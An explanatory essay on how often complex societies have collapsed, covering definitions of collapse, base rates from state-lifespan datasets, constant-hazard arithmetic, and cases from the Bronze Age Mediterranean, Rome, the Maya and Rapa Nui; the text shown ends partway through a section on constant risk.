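# How often complex societies have collapsed, and why particular collapses are hard to predict

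## What counts as a collapse, and what a base rate measures

A complex society collapses when, within a few decades, its government loses control and its economy shrinks. Its population often falls too, and any recovery takes a long time. Archaeologists and historians have described collapses on several continents, from early Mesopotamia to the Maya lowlands. More recently, a few researchers have tried to count them and work out how often they happen.

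Kemp notes in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse, that all past states have ended. Yet he knows of nobody living at the time who foresaw the end of the Bronze Age kingdoms, Rome or Han China. Sabin Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, a review of explanations for collapse, warns that an estimate of how long societies generally last is not enough to predict when a given one will fall. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how endings can be nearly certain in the long run even though each one is almost impossible to predict. That arithmetic requires a number of endings, which depends on what we count as an ending.

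### Definitions of collapse

Most later writers start from the definition of collapse that the archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988): "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means the number of specialised roles, levels of authority and institutions in a society. When it falls, there are fewer ranks and specialised occupations, central control weakens, trade and the flow of information decline, and people stop building monuments. The territory under a single government usually shrinks too.

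Each adjective in the definition is a test. "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. Charlemagne's Carolingian Empire does not meet this test, so Tainter treats its end as a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid" means no more than a few decades; anything slower is decline. "Significant" is relative to the size of the society, so a chiefdom that breaks up into feuding villages has collapsed just as an empire can. Tainter applies the test of speed rather loosely. His prime example, the Western Roman Empire, took about eighty years to go from the final division of the empire in 395 to the removal of its last emperor in 476, and it had already nearly disintegrated in the third century.

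In *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2005) defined a collapse as a drastic fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. A loss of people alone can therefore be enough, which Tainter's wording does not allow. Diamond explained the time condition by saying that few people would apply the word to the American downturn of 2008 or to the temporary fall in Ireland's population during the famine of 1846 to 1851. Requiring everyone to die would be too strict, since it would exclude most of the cases that scholars recognise. Diamond also conceded that the boundary between a collapse and a milder decline is arbitrary.

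The two definitions overlap enough to give a workable one, in which collapse is a rapid, lasting and substantial loss of a society's political and economic complexity, often with a fall in population. This definition excludes most economic disasters. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, compared historical collapses with the economist Robert Barro's list of twentieth-century slumps, in which a country's income per head fell by 15 per cent or more over three to eight years. Some European countries showed signs of collapse during and just after the world wars, but elsewhere the slumps came without any comparable loss of institutions.

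Not everyone accepts complexity as the measure of collapse. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, an essay by researchers at the University of British Columbia, points out that if collapse meant only the loss of a hierarchy, the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would count, though most people would celebrate it. The essay proposes defining collapse as a society's loss of its collective capacity to meet basic needs. That definition is reasonable for deciding what to prevent, but it is hard to use for counting ancient cases, because excavators can date the last palace or tax record far more easily than they can establish how well ordinary people ate.

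### Five events behind an end date

Lists of states that have ended usually record terminations, meaning the end of a state or empire by any route, rather than collapses specifically. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the largest such list, which covers more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Its end dates mark an important change in a state's form, function or sovereignty, as historians usually date it. Such a date, or what is popularly called a "fall", can refer to at least five different kinds of event.

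A change of dynasty is the mildest kind of ending. A general or a rival family seizes the throne, and officials go on collecting the same taxes from the same villages. Several Chinese states in MOROS ended this way. The Roman Republic also has an end date, although the Roman state continued as the Roman Empire.

Conquest can also leave complexity intact, or even increase it. In the sixth century BCE, Cyrus the Great of Persia ended Babylon's last period of power, and Mesopotamia passed to the first of a series of foreign empires. By Tainter's account, its farming, population density and cities grew unevenly over the following centuries. The great collapse on the Mesopotamian plain came more than a thousand years after Cyrus, between the seventh and tenth centuries CE. By the eleventh or twelfth century, the occupied area had shrunk to about 6 per cent of what it had been 500 years before.

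State failure means that the central government stops working, whether or not anyone replaces it. A state can fail without its population disappearing. In Somalia, the standard modern example, rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991 and no national government took over. According to Kemp, deaths in childbirth had nevertheless fallen by 30 per cent a decade later and infant mortality by 24 per cent, although school enrolment and adult literacy had declined.

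Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity, while most people imagine a fall in population. Both happened in Mycenaean Greece, a society of fortified palaces that broke down after about 1200 BCE. Writing and specialised craftsmen disappeared. Tainter reports that the number of occupied settlements dropped from 320 in the thirteenth century BCE to 40 in the eleventh, and cites estimates that the population fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

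Institutional breakdown and population loss do not always occur together, and archaeologists have begun to record them separately. *The human experience of social transformation* (Hegmon and Peeples, 2018) compared 18 upheavals in the American Southwest and the North Atlantic, and treated the two as separate variables. Earlier work in the same field used the term "continuity with change" for cases where institutions changed greatly but people mostly stayed where they were. Population loss is harder to establish than institutional breakdown because families who move from a city to the countryside leave few remains behind, so an excavator may be unable to tell whether they died or moved.

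A termination rate calculated from MOROS therefore includes many events that were not collapses and misses several that were. Kemp judges that most states that ended did not end in societal collapse, and MOROS does not yet identify which ones did. Kemp also left out 30 polities (independently governed political units of any size) because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. They include the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and the Maya, all of which appear in Tainter's survey of collapses.

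### From a list of endings to a rate

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of cases over a defined time. The group is called the reference class, and the choice of class affects the rate. Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, but the average for "mega-empires", which covered more than a million square kilometres, at 155. For a very large state, the narrower class gives a risk about twice as high, but that estimate is based on fewer cases.

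The rate is the number of endings divided by the total number of years that all the states in the class existed. If ten states lasted a combined 2,200 years and all ten ended, the rate of termination is ten in 2,200 state-years, or one in 220 per year. If only three of those endings were collapses (a number invented for this example), the rate of collapse is three in 2,200, or a little over 1 per cent per decade, compared with more than 4 per cent for termination. States that still exist are also included, because they add years to the total without adding an ending.

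The measured rate of collapse depends on where researchers decide one state ends and the next begins. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) uses a database of 168 empires that counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately. If a 1,000-year history is divided into four dynasties, it has four endings instead of one over the same number of years. Ciliberti argues that the overall pattern is robust to such choices. That may well be true of the shape of the distribution, but the rate for China alone would be very different if its dynasties were combined as Rome and Byzantium are.

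An average also doesn't show how the risk changes over a state's life. Researchers measure this with two tools from the study of human mortality and machine failure. The survival curve, written S(t), is the share of polities still existing at age t. Ciliberti built one by counting, for each age, how many of the 168 empires lasted at least that long and dividing by 168, so the curve starts at one and steps down. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a polity ends, given that it has survived so far. For humans, the hazard is the risk of death, which doubles roughly every six to seven years as they age, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

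### Constant hazard, for one state and for fifty

The simplest assumption is that the hazard does not change with age at all. If a state has a mean lifespan of m years, its chance of ending in any one year is then about 1/m, and its chance of getting through the year is 1 − 1/m. To last t years it has to get through t such years in a row. Multiplying the yearly chances together gives, very nearly,

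S(t) = exp(−t/m)

This is the exponential distribution, which engineers use for parts that fail by accident rather than through wear. It is the only distribution with a constant failure rate (*Exponential*, in the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards agency). Under this distribution, a state that has lasted 300 years has the same expected remaining lifetime as one founded yesterday, a property mathematicians call memorylessness.

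Haywood reported in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE followed this pattern. They ended at a constant rate, however long the emperor had already ruled, and half were over within ten years. The assumption fits whole states less well. The Washington State release describes a study of 324 pre-modern states in which the risk of termination rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. A constant hazard is still a good starting assumption because it needs only one number and makes it easy to see how the rate of collapse relates to its date.

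Samuel Arbesman found that ancient empires lasted roughly 220 years on average. With m = 220 years, the yearly chance of ending is about 1 in 220. Bettis and colleagues note that British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their yearly risk of ruin at or below 1 in 200. A typical empire was therefore about as safe in any one year as an insurer that only just meets this rule. The chance that an empire ends within a decade is 1 − exp(−10/220), or about 4 per cent. Over a century it is 37 per cent, and over a millennium 99 per cent.

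A state that faces the same risk of ending every year, and has a mean lifespan of 220 years, is almost certain to end within a thousand years, but the date is hard to predict. Half of such states end within about 152 years, but one in ten ends within 23 years of its founding and one in ten lasts more than 507. To be right about the end date eight times in ten, and equally likely to miss on either side, a forecaster would have to give a window more than 480 years wide. Better data on past empires would not narrow the window, because its width comes from the constant hazard and would remain even if the forecaster knew the mean lifespan exactly.

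Suppose fifty states exist at the same time, each with this hazard, and the end of one does not affect the others.

| Period | Chance that one named state ends | Expected endings among the fifty | Chance that at least one of the fifty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 10 years | 4% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 25 years | 11% | 5.4 | 99.7% |
| 100 years | 37% | 18.3 | almost 100% |

The ten-year row shows how much easier it is to predict that some state will end than to predict which one. A forecast of at least one ending in the coming decade will be right nine times in ten, and about two endings is a sensible guess. But a forecast that a particular state will end in that decade will be wrong about 96 times in a hundred. The chance of correctly naming the next state to end is only 1 in 50, since nothing in the model distinguishes one state from another. A forecaster can improve on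 those odds only by knowing something about a particular state that the base rate leaves out.

The 90 per cent depends on the states being independent, and there is good historical reason to doubt that they are. Groups of neighbouring states have sometimes collapsed together, as the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean did around 1200 BCE. If the fifty states formed five blocks of ten, and all the states in a block always ended together, each state would still have a 4 per cent chance of ending in a given decade, and the long-run average would still be about two endings per decade. But the chance of seeing any ending in a decade would drop from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Four decades in five would have no endings, and each of the others would have at least ten.

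## What excavated and documented collapses show

Historians know about the end of the Bronze Age kingdoms almost entirely from excavation, along with a few letters and royal inscriptions. The same is true of most early collapses. Archaeologists have to use what people stopped building, making and writing to work out that a government fell, and then date the change closely enough to say what came before it.

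### How archaeologists recognise and date a collapse

At a single site, the clearest sign of collapse is a destruction layer, the ash and rubble of a building that burned or fell down. It can mislead because an ordinary kitchen fire also leaves ash. Sites that people simply left have no such layer, but their walls show no repairs after a certain point. Surveyors count the occupied sites across a region in each period to see whether one town failed or many did.

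Writing and monumental building tend to stop when the rulers who paid for them lose power, but the rulers' subjects may stay where they are. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) write in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* that the last inscribed date at a Maya city probably marks the decline of a political system, and that people may have lived there long afterwards. Simpler goods are evidence that a region has lost specialists or trade routes, as when its potters give up the wheel or its smiths can no longer get tin.

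Researchers often estimate a region's past population by adding together the probability curves of all its radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more charcoal and bone behind. Chance and the conversion of radiocarbon ages into calendar years also make the total rise and fall, so a dip in the curve does not necessarily mean that the population fell. Ancient DNA provides an independent check, because the descendants of a population that once shrank to a few people have unusually little genetic variety.

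A drought can only have caused a collapse if it came first, and many climate records are too loosely dated to establish the order. In *Crisis in Context*, Knapp and Manning (2016) re-examined a sediment core from Tell Tweini, on the Syrian coast, that an earlier team had used to attribute the crisis around 1200 BCE to drought. The key sample came from the last wet phase before the drought and could date from between about 1310 and 1106 BCE. As of 2014, this was the best-dated climate record for the period in the region. The earlier team had also dated the town's destruction to 1194–1190 BCE. When Knapp and Manning analysed the same radiocarbon dates with a more suitable model, the most likely range was 1182–1111 BCE, entirely later than the earlier estimate.

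Tree rings and layered stalagmites are much more precise. The best Anatolian tree-ring record for the period is accurate to about three years, and a stalagmite from Yucatán to about six.

### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE

In the thirteenth century BCE, the Hittite Empire in Anatolia (now Turkey), Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and the small palace states of Mycenaean Greece fought, traded and exchanged envoys. They needed one another because copper and tin, which make bronze, almost never occur in the same place. Much of this system broke down between about 1220 and 1170 BCE. The historian Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, writes that nearly all the Greek palaces fell between about 1200 and 1180, and that the Hittite Empire was gone by about 1170. He considers the collapse considerably more severe than the fall of the western Roman Empire.

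Greece suffered most, losing its palaces, its script and most of its settlements. Even there, the end may have been slower than the burning of the palaces suggests. Stockhammer (2024), in *The Collapse of the Mycenaean Palaces Revisited*, describes it as the result of about fifty years of social and political change. Much survived elsewhere. Assyria shrank but did not fall. Egypt fought off its invaders and then lost its power abroad, but its dynasty lasted until 1077 BCE. The ports of Sidon and Byblos survived as major centres. On Cyprus, people left many towns over 100 to 150 years, but three coastal towns grew into new seats of authority.

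Archaeologists now dispute how much destruction there was. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, Millek (2023) traced 153 reported destructions back to the original excavation reports and rejected 94 of them, or 61 per cent. Some had happened outside the period, such as the burning of the final palace at Knossos in the fourteenth century BCE. In other cases the excavators had inferred destruction from very little evidence, such as burnt material in a pit at Iria in Greece. Others appeared only in later books, whose writers had misreported the excavators' findings. Knapp and Manning name seven sites on Cyprus where monumental buildings were destroyed in this period, but Millek finds no good evidence of destruction around 1200 BCE at four of them. His findings make the collapse less violent and less sudden, but the palaces and the Hittite state still came to an end.

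Better evidence has at least ruled out some proposed causes. Nineteenth-century scholars blamed an invasion by Greek-speaking Dorians, but the decipherment of the Mycenaean script in 1952 proved that the people of the palaces already spoke Greek. Devereaux also dismisses the eruption of Hekla in Iceland, which happened at least forty years too late to explain the fall of the palaces. The role of earthquakes is still disputed. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* (2026) lists them as a contributing cause in Greece, along with drought, migration and unstable trade, while the Greek newspaper Proto Thema reports a study that found a destructive earthquake unlikely at Tiryns and Midea.

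Drought has the best-dated evidence. In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) measured the rings of juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. Narrow rings there usually mean a dry spring and summer. Farmers prepared for one bad harvest, so the researchers looked for very dry years in a row. They found that 1198, 1197 and 1196 BCE were all in the driest 6.25 per cent of years, and that no other run of even two such years occurred between about 1270 and 1135. The last known Hittite king had come to the throne around 1207. Excavators now believe that the royal administration left Hattusa before the city burned, though they once thought attackers had set the fire. The newer view fits a failure of supplies at least as well as a siege.

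A climate simulation described in Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026) helps explain the severity. The region slowly dried over the past 8,000 years, and its worst droughts came when several shorter natural cycles coincided. Devereaux adds that the places that suffered most, Greece and Anatolia, depended on rain, while Egypt and Mesopotamia had irrigation. That pattern suggests that dependence on rain made places more vulnerable, though Sidon and Byblos were also in the rain-fed zone and survived.

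### The western Roman Empire

Chronicles, laws and letters survive from Rome, so the order of events is far clearer. The western government lost control of Britain around 410 CE. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the taxes and grain of Rome's richest western province. With less revenue, the emperors could pay fewer soldiers, and they lost more provinces as a result. By 476, when a general deposed the last western emperor, the government controlled little beyond Italy.

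In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins used everyday objects to measure Rome's decline. Roman peasants ate from well-made pottery and kept their animals under tiled roofs. In Britain, within a few decades of the end of Roman rule, potters stopped using the wheel, builders stopped using mortar and brick, and coins went out of daily use. Ward-Perkins judged that the British economy was simpler in the fifth century than before the Romans came. In Italy and North Africa the same decline took about two centuries. The city of Rome had several hundred thousand inhabitants in 400 and probably fewer than 100,000 by the middle of the sixth century.

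A great deal survived. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453, the Church kept its bishops and its Latin, and the Gothic kings who ruled Italy after 493 kept the Senate and employed Roman officials. Historians who follow Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) therefore describe a long transformation of religion and culture, and many of them avoid the word "fall". Ward-Perkins wrote his book against this view. A bishop's library could be intact in a town whose inhabitants no longer had roof tiles, so the two sides are partly looking at different things.

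Scholars agree even less on the causes. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 explanations that writers had offered for the fall of Rome. Rome's collapse is the best documented in the ancient world, so a firm explanation is unlikely for less documented ones, such as that of the Hittites.

### The Classic Maya lowlands

The Classic Maya had dozens of cities, each under its own king, in the lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico. The cities shared a script and a calendar but never had a single government. Between about 800 and 1000 CE the southern cities lost their kings and then most of their people. Nobody carved a dated monument anywhere in the lowlands after 998. The change took well over a century, so it meets Tainter's test of speed only if each city counts as a separate collapse.

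While the southern cities were emptying, some in the drier north grew. *Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* (2022) describes this uneven timing as a sign that several stresses were at work, and lists overpopulation, deforestation and war among the explanations scholars have proposed. The northern growth is hard to explain by drought alone, because the north received less rain to begin with.

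James and colleagues tested the link in the north itself. Their stalagmite, from a cave in Yucatán, grew about a millimetre a year, so they could take around twelve samples from each annual layer and identify the rainy season. Between 871 and 1021 CE they found eight droughts of three years or more. The longest lasted thirteen years, from 929 to 942, whereas the longest in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. They compared the droughts with the histories of two cities. Uxmal's inscriptions date only from 895 to 907, and its political system probably ended around 950. Chichén Itzá, less than 150 kilometres away, recovered and flourished into the late 900s. It collected tribute over a wide area and may have traded maize to central Mexico for more durable goods. It declined only in the eleventh century, when other records from the region indicate an even worse drought.

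The comparison is persuasive evidence of how long the droughts lasted, but weaker evidence of their effect on any one event. The last inscriptions around Uxmal date from a period with three droughts in quick succession. By the researchers' dates, those droughts took up about two thirds of the years from 893 to 916, so a king who stopped carving monuments at a random time in that period would probably have stopped during a drought. The whole sequence could also be six years too early or too late, which is enough to match an inscription from a wet year with a dry one.

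*Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues, 2023) offers a slightly different explanation, based on a stalagmite from Belize, further south. Between 700 and 800 CE the rains became less regular as well as scarcer, so farmers could no longer tell when to plant. This would have hurt rulers whose authority rested on foreseeing the seasons.

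Independent Maya kingdoms lasted until the Spanish conquered the last of them in 1697, and several million people speak Mayan languages today.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, was long the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. Polynesians settled it by about 1250 CE, carved hundreds of giant statues and lost their forest. According to the "ecocide" theory, the population grew to about 15,000, ran out of wood and food, and crashed in the 1600s amid famine and war. Europeans first arrived in 1722, and visitors that century estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000. On this theory, the population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent.

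Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for the crash in the genomes of fifteen islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people lived after the supposed crash but almost certainly before the disasters of the 1860s. The researchers estimated past population size from how neighbouring stretches of DNA stay together over generations. The population was smallest about 800 years before the islanders were born, around the time of settlement, and then grew steadily. The team also simulated many possible histories, some with a second fall in the 1600s. The real genomes best matched a history with no fall in the 1600s, and did not match histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the people survived one.

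Radiocarbon dates from the island provide separate but weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) fitted four models of population growth to these dates. None produced a collapse before European contact, although there were too few dates to tell which model was right.

The genetic result rules out a large crash. It is weaker evidence against a smaller one, in which perhaps a quarter of the people died, and the method cannot give a headcount. It also does not test whether chiefs lost power or why the carving stopped. The island did lose its forest, although rats that came with the settlers probably ate many of the palm seeds. But the best-documented population collapse on Rapa Nui had outside causes. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders, smallpox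 followed, and only about 110 people were left.

### Tainter's diminishing returns and Diamond's environmental damage

Tainter wanted one explanation for collapses as different as those of Rome and the Maya. He began from the idea that societies add complexity to solve problems. A state facing raids creates a frontier army, then a tax office to fund it, then inspectors to oversee the tax office. Each addition takes food and labour. People usually try the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later additions bring less benefit for the same resources. In an invented example, the first 20 units of government spending bring 100 units of benefit, the next 20 bring 30, and the next 20 bring only 5. The last layer costs four times the benefit it brings, but the state cannot easily abolish it because the problem it was meant to solve is still there.

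Collapse then becomes more likely for two reasons. The state has no reserves left for a bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have survived, and its subjects contribute more and get less in return, so a province or a village may be better off leaving. On this view, collapse can be a sensible way for those who remain to economize. Tainter added that a weakened state with strong neighbours will be conquered, and only one without them can collapse into a simpler society. If he was right, this helps explain why so many terminations were not collapses.

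Rome fits the argument well. While the empire was expanding, captured treasure paid for the next war. Once expansion stopped, the emperors had to defend a long frontier out of ordinary harvests. They reduced the silver in the coinage until it was below 5 per cent in the 260s, and later emperors raised taxes to support a larger army and bureaucracy. Some peasants abandoned their land rather than pay. But the eastern empire had the same coinage, laws and bureaucracy, and it survived the fifth century. Tainter answered that the east was richer and easier to defend, which is reasonable, but it means that diminishing returns do not decide the outcome by themselves. The benefits of complexity in an ancient state are also very hard to measure, and without a measure, anyone can conclude after a collapse that the returns must have been falling.

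Diamond gave more weight to environmental damage. In *Collapse* he examined each society under five headings: damage to its environment, changes in climate, hostile neighbours, the loss of friendly trading partners, and its response to its problems. Deforestation and soil erosion are prominent in his cases, which include the Maya and the Norse settlers of Greenland. Rapa Nui mattered most to him because it had no neighbours that could have contributed to its collapse, and he thought it was the closest to a purely ecological case. Genetic evidence has since weakened his account of Rapa Nui more than that of any other case.

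Tainter had already objected to this kind of explanation in 1988. He argued that coping with shortages is part of what complex societies do, so a shortage explains nothing until we know why a society failed to deal with it. Diamond tried to explain such failures under his fifth heading. A group may fail to foresee a problem, fail to notice it after it begins, decide not to act because powerful people profit from it, or try to solve it and fail. The list is sensible, but it covers almost every way of getting something wrong, so it is easier to apply after a collapse than before one.

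### Collapse or transformation

Other scholars think that both men were explaining something that seldom happened. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote that "ancient states and civilizations do not collapse at all", if collapse means the complete end of a political system and its civilisation. In 2009 the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited *Questioning Collapse*, in which fifteen authors re-examined Diamond's cases. They argued that people had moved, reorganised and kept much of their culture, and that calling them extinct insulted their living descendants.

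Guy Middleton, an archaeologist who has written widely on Mycenaean Greece, makes the narrower complaint that writers often fail to say what collapsed and treat the end of a palace as the end of a civilisation. Knapp and Manning report that he also thinks modern worries about climate have made archaeologists readier to accept environmental explanations they would once have dismissed as too simple. The geographer Karl Butzer compared five Old World cases in *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012) and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. In his account, poor government and insecurity weaken a state over a long period, and a famine or an invasion may then set off the breakdown. Its severity depends on leaders, elites and beliefs as much as on the original shock.

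Reviewing *Questioning Collapse* in *Nature*, Diamond objected that it made no sense to call a society resilient when most of its people had vanished, or when it had lost writing and state government for centuries. In *Resilience and Rebirth*, the archaeologist Cline (2024) follows eight societies after 1200 BCE and agrees with the critics about only some of them. He finds that the Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient, the Cypriots and Phoenicians transformed themselves, and the Hittites and Mycenaeans collapsed almost completely. He warns that calling all of these outcomes transitions risks hiding how much people suffered.

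Much of the disagreement is about scale. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (2024), a comment on a theory of why civilisations burn out, argues that Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá were local collapses within wider regions that reorganised. This is compatible with Tainter's definition of collapse, which does not require a society's people or language to vanish. By that definition, the Hittite Empire collapsed even though smaller neo-Hittite states carried on some of its traditions. The critics have been more successful at correcting details. They were right to doubt the population crash on Rapa Nui, and Millek's audit supports their suspicion that the literature exaggerates destruction. But nobody has found evidence of a Mycenaean palace administration continuing after 1150 BCE, or of a line of kings still ruling the great southern Maya cities in 1000 CE.

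### What cases chosen by their outcome can prove

The four cases show that complex societies can collapse in more than one way. Rome lost its revenue province by province, while the Hittites may have run out of food in three years. Cases can also refute general claims, such as the claim that drought always produces the same result. Uxmal and Chichén Itzá had much the same climate but different histories.

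Tainter and Diamond looked mainly for societies that had collapsed, so their cases can't be used to calculate a rate of collapse. Collecting more cases this way would not help, because the count would still leave out societies that were at risk but did not collapse.

The same gap makes causes hard to identify. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 200 societies collapsed, and that 16 of those 20 had just had a severe drought. If 144 of the 180 survivors had also had a drought, then drought made no difference, because one society in ten collapsed with or without it. If only 18 of the survivors had had one, the risk of collapse was 47 per cent after a drought and about 2 per cent otherwise. A researcher who studied only the 20 collapses would see the same evidence in both cases.

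The Gordion tree rings record three runs of three exceptionally dry years between about 1497 and 797 BCE. One was in 1198–1196, and another was in 1494–1492, when the Hittite kingdom was already more than a century old. The kingdom survived the earlier drought, so a drought of that severity was not enough on its own to destroy it. Plague, usurpers and raids from the north had also troubled the Hittites for centuries without bringing them down. Manning and colleagues accept this, and treat the drought of the 1190s as a last blow to a state already under strain.

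Diamond included some societies that avoided collapse, such as the Pacific island of Tikopia and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. He and Barry Rolett also compared dozens of Pacific islands to find out why some lost their forests and others kept them. Deforestation was worst on dry, cool and remote islands, and Rapa Nui is all three. This was a proper comparison because the sample included both outcomes, but it explained deforestation rather than collapse, and on Rapa Nui at least, deforestation does not seem to have led to a population crash.

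## How long states and empires have lasted

Lists of states are better than collections of famous collapses for estimating how often states end, because their compilers looked for states of every kind and recorded when each one began and ended. Researchers who have used these lists broadly agree that states last two to three centuries on average, or slightly more, but they disagree about whether the risk of ending grows as states get older. All of their figures are for terminations, which are not always collapses.

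### The lists

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) gives an average lifespan of about 220 years for 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. It uses data on the sizes and dates of early empires that the political scientist Rein Taagepera published in 1978 and 1979. The list, reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, runs from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now south-western Iran. Twenty-one of the 41 lasted 130 years or less, but a few very long-lived empires raise the average considerably, and without Elam it would be about 20 years lower.

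Taagepera was interested in the size of states, and some of the durations seem to cover only the period when a state was large. The duration given for the Hittites is 130 years, although their kingdom was already more than a century old in the 1490s BCE and lasted until about 1200 BCE.

Ciliberti used a newer database of 168 empires, which economists had compiled to study trade, and got an average of 298 years and a median of 210. The shortest-lived entries include Hitler's Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's kingdom at Palmyra, which lasted only a few years. The longest-lived are the Pandyan dynasty of southern India and, again, Elam, each listed here at around 2,000 years. Together they account for about 8 per cent of the combined duration of all 168 empires.

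MOROS, the largest list, leaves out Elam. To compile it, Kemp and Oscar Rousham started with three surveys by Taagepera, a four-volume encyclopedia of empires, and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states after 1815. They also used Seshat, a historical databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. After removing duplicates, they searched the wider literature and added 22 states, most of them Chinese or Korean. To qualify, a state needed an apparatus that could impose rules, institutions that worked without a charismatic ruler, and continuous control of territory beyond a single city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed that it was a state. Where historians disagreed about a date, the list gives the lowest and highest credible estimates.

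Kemp had no equally strict test for endings, because the experts whose dates he used seldom explain what they mean by an end. But he marked the coups and changes of dynasty he identified, so other researchers can remove them.

The 30 polities that Kemp left out include Elam, Venice, the Papal States, and well-known subjects of collapse research such as the Maya and Rapa Nui. Venice and the Papal States each lasted about a thousand years, so adding them would probably raise the average lifespan. Kemp expects to clarify the status of many of the 30 and include them in a later version.

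These lists overlap a good deal. MOROS takes entries from both Taagepera and Seshat, and an earlier list by Kemp, which the BBC published in 2019, built on Arbesman's work. When the lists' averages agree, this is partly because they contain many of the same empires.

### Counting Rome once and China many times

Joining successive states into one entry raises the average lifespan, just as it lowers the rate of endings. Ciliberti's database joins Rome and Byzantium but not the Chinese dynasties, and simple arithmetic shows how much each choice matters. (The paper is not quite consistent about this, because its five longest-lived empires include Rome and Byzantium as separate entries.)

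Counting Rome and Byzantium as one empire or two barely changes the average lifespan. The 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, an average of 298 years each. If the list counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire, separating them would make 169 and lower the average to 296 years.

China has a larger effect because it had so many dynasties. Kemp describes a study of 22 of them between 221 BCE and 1912 CE. If Ciliberti's database has a similar number, treating them as one continuous state would reduce the 168 entries to about 147 and raise the average lifespan to about 341 years. In China, 22 dynasties ended in 2,132 years, an average of one every 97 years.

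The table shows how such choices affect the two averages, assuming that joining states leaves the total number of years unchanged.

| Way of counting | Entries | Average lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman's list as printed | 41 | 215 years |
| The same, with Rome and Byzantium joined | 40 | 221 years |
| The same, without Elam | 40 | 196 years |
| Ciliberti's database as published | 168 | 298 years |
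| The same, with Rome and Byzantium separate | 169 | 296 years |
| The same, without the two longest-lived empires | 166 | 277 years |
| The same, with 22 Chinese dynasties joined | 147 | 341 years |

Compilers can disagree about how long a single dynasty lasted. The Qin united China in 221 BCE and fell about 15 years later, and Kemp's 2019 list gives it 14 years. Taagepera gives "Ch'in", an older spelling of the same name, 290 years and dates its "adulthood" to 90 BCE. The Qin had been gone for more than a century by then, so the entry must also cover the Han dynasty that followed.

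### Empires that ended at full size

Ciliberti also examined whether empires shrink before they end. As a rough measure of size, Ciliberti counted how many modern countries each empire covered at different dates. Each empire's lifespan was then rescaled to run from zero to one so that long and short ones could be averaged together. The average empire started at about two thirds of its greatest size, grew until 80 per cent of its lifespan had passed, and then shrank a little. It was still about its lifetime average size at the end.

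Empires that lasted less than three centuries grew by about half and then stayed at that size until they ended. Nearly all the shrinking happened in longer-lived empires, such as the western Roman Empire, which lost its provinces one after another. But if lifespans follow Ciliberti's fitted curve, nearly two thirds of empires end before they are 300 years old, so in most cases people at the time would have had no warning from shrinking territory.

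Ciliberti explains the growth with a simple model. An empire expands along its borders in proportion to its size, its neighbours push back, and outside events help or harm it at random. If we ignore the outside events and treat every empire as average, the model reduces to

dX/dt = αX(1 − γX)

where X is the empire's size, α is its natural growth rate and γ measures the resistance of its neighbours. The solution is a logistic curve, which rises and then flattens out. It fits the short-lived empires with a growth rate of about 1.1 per cent a year. Nothing in the equation can bring an empire down, so Ciliberti infers that large empires usually fall to something rare from outside, such as an invasion or a climate disaster.

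That inference is weak. A count of modern countries does not change when an empire loses a province but keeps another part of the same country, and it doesn't reflect falling tax revenue or a mutiny. An empire that broke up over its last ten years might also appear intact until the end, depending on how often the database records its size. The result is better evidence that territory is a poor guide to how much longer an empire will last.

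### The case for a constant risk

Arbesman found that an exponential curve, which implies that an empire's risk of ending does not change with age, described the 41 lifespans well. According to Discover, he accepted that more complicated formulas could describe them more precisely, but preferred one with a single parameter. Discover also compared each empire's date with its duration and found a correlation of −0.23. Earlier empires tended to last slightly longer, but the date explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in duration.

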